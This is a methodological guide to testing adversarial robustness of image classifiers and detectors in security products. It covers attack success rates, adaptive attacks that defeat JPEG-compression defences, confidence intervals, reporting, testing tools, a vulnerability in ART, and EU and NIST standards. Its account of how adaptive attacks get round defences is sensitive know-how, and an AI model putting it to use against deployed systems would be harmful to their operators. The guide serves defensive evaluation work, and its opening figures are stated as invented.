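The figures in this table are invented. A vendor tests a classifier on 1,000 images, with and without JPEG compression applied before classification. The "old attack" reuses the PGD images built without JPEG, and the adaptive attack accounts for the compression. For simplicity, any image that the classifier originally got wrong stays wrong under every attack.

| Set-up | Correct out of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 95% interval for attack success |
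|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG, no attack | 940 | – | – |
| No JPEG, PGD | 188 | 80.0% | 77–82% |
| JPEG, no attack | 910 | – | – |
| JPEG, old attack | 640 | 29.7% | 27–33% |
| JPEG, adaptive attack | 230 | 74.7% | 72–77% |

Under the old attack, the classifier mislabels 270 of the 910 JPEG-compressed images it had classified correctly before the attack, or 29.7%. Under the adaptive attack, it mislabels 680, or 74.7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that compression cuts attack success from 80% to 30%, but an attacker who knows about the compression still succeeds about three quarters of the time.

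Compression saves 42 images from a well-informed attacker (230 against 188) but loses 30 when nobody attacks. If all mistakes are equally bad, it helps only when more than about 42% of images are under attack. The break-even point calculated from the old attack would be about 6%.

### How the denominator can flatter a defence

If a product classifies 910 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 680 of those, the attack success rate is 74.7%. Dividing by all 1,000 images instead lowers the rate to 68% and makes the product look more robust, because the 90 images it already got wrong can't count as successful attacks.

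A vendor could also report the share of damage repaired. PGD spoiled 752 images without JPEG compression. Under the old attack, compression reduces that number by 452, so the vendor could claim that compression "neutralises 60% of attacks". Under the adaptive attack, the same calculation gives 5.6%. Neither percentage includes the 30 ordinary images that compression spoiled.

Defences that refuse suspicious images leave the most room for inflated accuracy figures. Suppose a detector refuses 700 of 1,000 attacked images, and the classifier gets 210 of the other 300 right. If the vendor leaves out the refusals, accuracy under attack is 70%, although only 21% of the images received a correct answer. HEART warns that its own evaluation drops detected images in this way and displays a robust accuracy of 1 if the detector catches everything. In its example, the detector caught all 12 of the PGD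 images it had trained on but only three of 12 black-box attack images.

Refusing an image can be the right outcome, as when an identity check turns away an impostor, but the same check may also turn away honest customers. A fair report gives the number of correct, wrong and refused results separately for attacked and ordinary images.

Testing an object detector also requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. Winter and colleagues found that one attack counted as successful only when a box with the chosen wrong label overlapped the object by more than 0.3. Another evaluation counted a detection as correct only if the overlap exceeded 0.5 and the score passed a threshold that varied by detector. The same set of boxes could produce different success rates under these two rules.

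### How many trials are enough?

A result from a limited number of trials has a margin of error, which a Wilson interval estimates. If p is the observed rate and n the number of trials, the interval runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If many testers repeated the same experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

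| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 148 of 240 | 61.7% | 55–68% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 7 of 12 | 58.3% | 32–81% |
| 4 of 12 | 33.3% | 14–61% |

The first row is noRecognition's result against the detector from a real camera, and its interval doesn't account for the selection effect described earlier. Wei and colleagues' patch succeeded in all 20 photographs on two of their phones, which shows only that its success rate there is probably above 84%. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), would give exactly 100% with no uncertainty, so the Wilson interval is better for small trials. The last two rows are HEART's results on 12 images, which are adequate for teaching but far too imprecise to guide a purchase.

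If an attack's success rate is near 50%, about 100 trials give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, 400 give five, and 2,400 give two. Showing that an attack works less than 1% of the time takes about 380 trials with no successes.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but video frames rarely are. Suppose the 240 trials were 20 frames from each of 12 walks past a camera, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same walk. They would carry about as much information as 23 independent trials, and the interval would widen to 41–79%. Filming more people on more days narrows the interval far more than taking more frames from the same walk.

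When two set-ups use the same images, the tester should compare them image by image. In the invented table, the model gets 42 more images right with JPEG under the adaptive attack than without JPEG under PGD. If it gets 60 images right only with JPEG and 18 only without, the standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 18), or 9 images, so a gap of 42 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An interval can be narrow even when the attack is weak. The old attack's success rate on the JPEG system has an interval of 27–33%, but the adaptive attack succeeds 75% of the time.

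### Curves, false alarms and worst cases

Testing at a single budget can hide differences in robustness between two products. Suppose two classifiers both keep 40% accuracy at ε = 8/255. At 2/255 the first keeps 85% and the second 60%, but at 16/255 the first keeps 5% and the second 30%. The better choice depends on how large a change the attacker can make, so the report should plot accuracy over a range of budgets. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, includes an example that runs PGD at eight values of ε from 0 to 1. The run at ε = 1 also serves as the unlimited-budget check described earlier. The horizontal axis could instead be the size or distance of a patch, or the number of queries in a black-box attack.

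False alarms per camera per day, measured at the operating threshold, is a more useful figure than the false-positive rate Winter and colleagues describe, which divides false detections by all the detector's predictions. Five false detections among 1,000 predictions in a busy station give a rate of 0.5%, and five in an empty yard with no other predictions give 100%, but the guard is interrupted five times in either case. One day of footage without a false alarm shows only that the rate is probably below three a day. To show that it is below one a week, the tester needs about three weeks of typical footage without a false alarm.

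When a defence changes the scores, comparing products at the same false-alarm rate is fairer than comparing them at the same threshold. Otherwise, a vendor can hide missed intruders by making the camera more sensitive, which also causes more false alarms.

Averages also hide the attack that works best, so the headline figure should count only the images the model still classifies correctly under every attack in the threat model, as AutoAttack's does. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh report that a digit classifier's accuracy was 97.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack but 1.35% under PGD. The average, about 50%, is far from the result for either attack.

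The same table shows why attacks should be compared at equal budgets. Its image-quality scores imply that PGD typically changed pixels nearly three times as much as FGSM, which cut accuracy to 10%, so PGD's lead partly reflects a bigger change. A fairer comparison is between FGSM and the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start), which distorted images about as much as FGSM and cut accuracy to 2%. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed images as much as PGD did but almost never fooled the classifier, which suggests poor attack settings rather than a robust classifier.

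Testers should report the worst result across conditions as well as across attacks, because a burglar can choose to come at night. But when there are many small groups of trials, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. If a camera's true detection rate is 80% in each of 20 conditions, and the tester runs 20 trials in each, there is nearly an even chance that at least one condition will score 60% or less. Running new trials in the condition that scored worst would show whether the weakness is real.

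### What the report should state

NIST (2026) plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty together for each model in a new evaluation programme. An adversarial test also needs the threat model, the attack and the pipeline. For the invented classifier, a complete result might read:

> Under adaptive PGD, the product classified 230 of 1,000 images correctly (23.0%, 95% interval 20.5–25.7%), compared with 910 without an attack. The attack could change the uploaded file within an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255. It used 200 steps and five restarts, with BPDA to approximate gradients through JPEG compression at quality 75. The product ran software version 4.2 with a threshold of 0.50.

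The report should take its settings from the saved configuration, because descriptions written by hand can stop matching the code. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* gives the budget as 0.05 in its text but sets it to 0.1 in its code. The guide also draws only detections that score above 0.8, while the DoD tutorial uses a threshold of 0.5 for the same kind of detector, so a reader can't compare the two sets of pictures.

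The report should list failed and abandoned attacks too, with the time or queries spent on each. Testers can publish the settings and counts but share printable patterns and working attack files only with the vendor and the buyer.

### Which software to use

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope of the common tools. It covers evasion (fooling a trained model), poisoning of training data, model theft and leaks of private training data. Version 1.20.0 added support for YOLO version 8 and later detectors and removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*.

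Foolbox is narrower and simpler, with gradient-based and decision-based attacks. PyUp dates Foolbox's latest version, 3.3.4, to March 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits in the year to June 2026. The project lists PyTorch 1.10.1, which dates from 2021, as its test version. Foolbox may still run on newer PyTorch versions, but nobody seems to be testing whether it does.

HEART is a selection of ART's tools with a common format for defence testing. It currently covers only evasion attacks on image classifiers and object detectors. Version 0.7.0 is dated July 2025 on piwheels' *heart-library* page.

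NIST's *Dioptra* page describes a platform for designing, running and tracking experiments, which saves snapshots of models and settings so that others can reproduce a test. It is meant for developers, buyers' laboratories and auditors. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that users can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported that Dioptra left its trial phase in July 2024.

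| Tool | Main use | Latest version | Maintenance, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Attacks and defences for many kinds of model | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Widely used, but no release for 11 months |
| Foolbox | Quick attacks and curves over ε | 3.3.4, March 2024 | Dormant |
| HEART | Evasion tests in a US defence format | 0.7.0, July 2025 | Documentation still at 0.7.0 |
| Dioptra | Running and recording tests | 1.1.0 | In active development |

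ART is a reasonable choice for generating attacks and Dioptra for keeping records, though a small team could keep good records without it. Whichever of these tools they use, testers still have to write a loss function for a face matcher, reproduce a camera's pipeline and count alarms on video.

Test software can itself be a security risk, especially when a vendor supplies the model file. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1 that lets a malicious model file run its own code when ART's component for the Kubeflow platform loads it. In June 2026, 1.20.1 was the newest version listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, so testers could not yet fix the flaw by updating. Testers should open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine, with the loader restricted to reading weights.

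### Standards and law

NIST AI 100-2, the terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks and defences and discusses their limits, but it doesn't prescribe a test. NIST says the 2025 edition added an index of attacks and mitigations to help people communicate consistently. Using NIST's terms in a test report takes little effort and prevents misunderstandings.

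ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, in which testers try to prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated range. A third part, on statistical methods, was in preparation in 2025. The series can apply to a network in any of these products, but it sets no minimum robust accuracy, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

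Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against adversarial examples. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the levels of these three qualities that the provider has tested, so a buyer of a high-risk product has a legal basis for asking about them.

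Which security products Article 15 reaches depends mainly on what they are for:

| Product | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that searches passers-by for banned visitors | Yes, where the law allows such use at all |
| Face verification that only confirms a claimed identity | Generally no, because the Act excludes it from the high-risk biometric uses |
| Person detector in a private yard | Generally no, though one that authorities use for border control can be high-risk |
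| Number-plate reader | Not as such, though a particular police use might be |
| Airport baggage scanner | Indirectly, because EU aviation-security rules must take these requirements into account |
| Phishing detector | Generally no |

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and under its original timetable the high-risk rules were to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Vendors and buyers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their product.

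None of these three documents gives a pass mark, such as a robust accuracy of 80% at ε = 8/255. A universal figure would make little sense, because a missed knife and a missed phishing page have different consequences and the attackers have different capabilities. The buyer therefore has to set a number in the contract, and should state whether it applies to the observed rate or to the lower end of its confidence interval.

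Suppose the contract requires a camera to detect at least 90% of people under a stated attack, judged by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A camera that detects 184 of 200 people scores 92%, but its interval starts at 87%, so it fails. A camera that detects 920 of 1,000 also scores 92%, but it passes because its interval starts just above 90%. The rule gives the vendor a reason to pay for a larger test.
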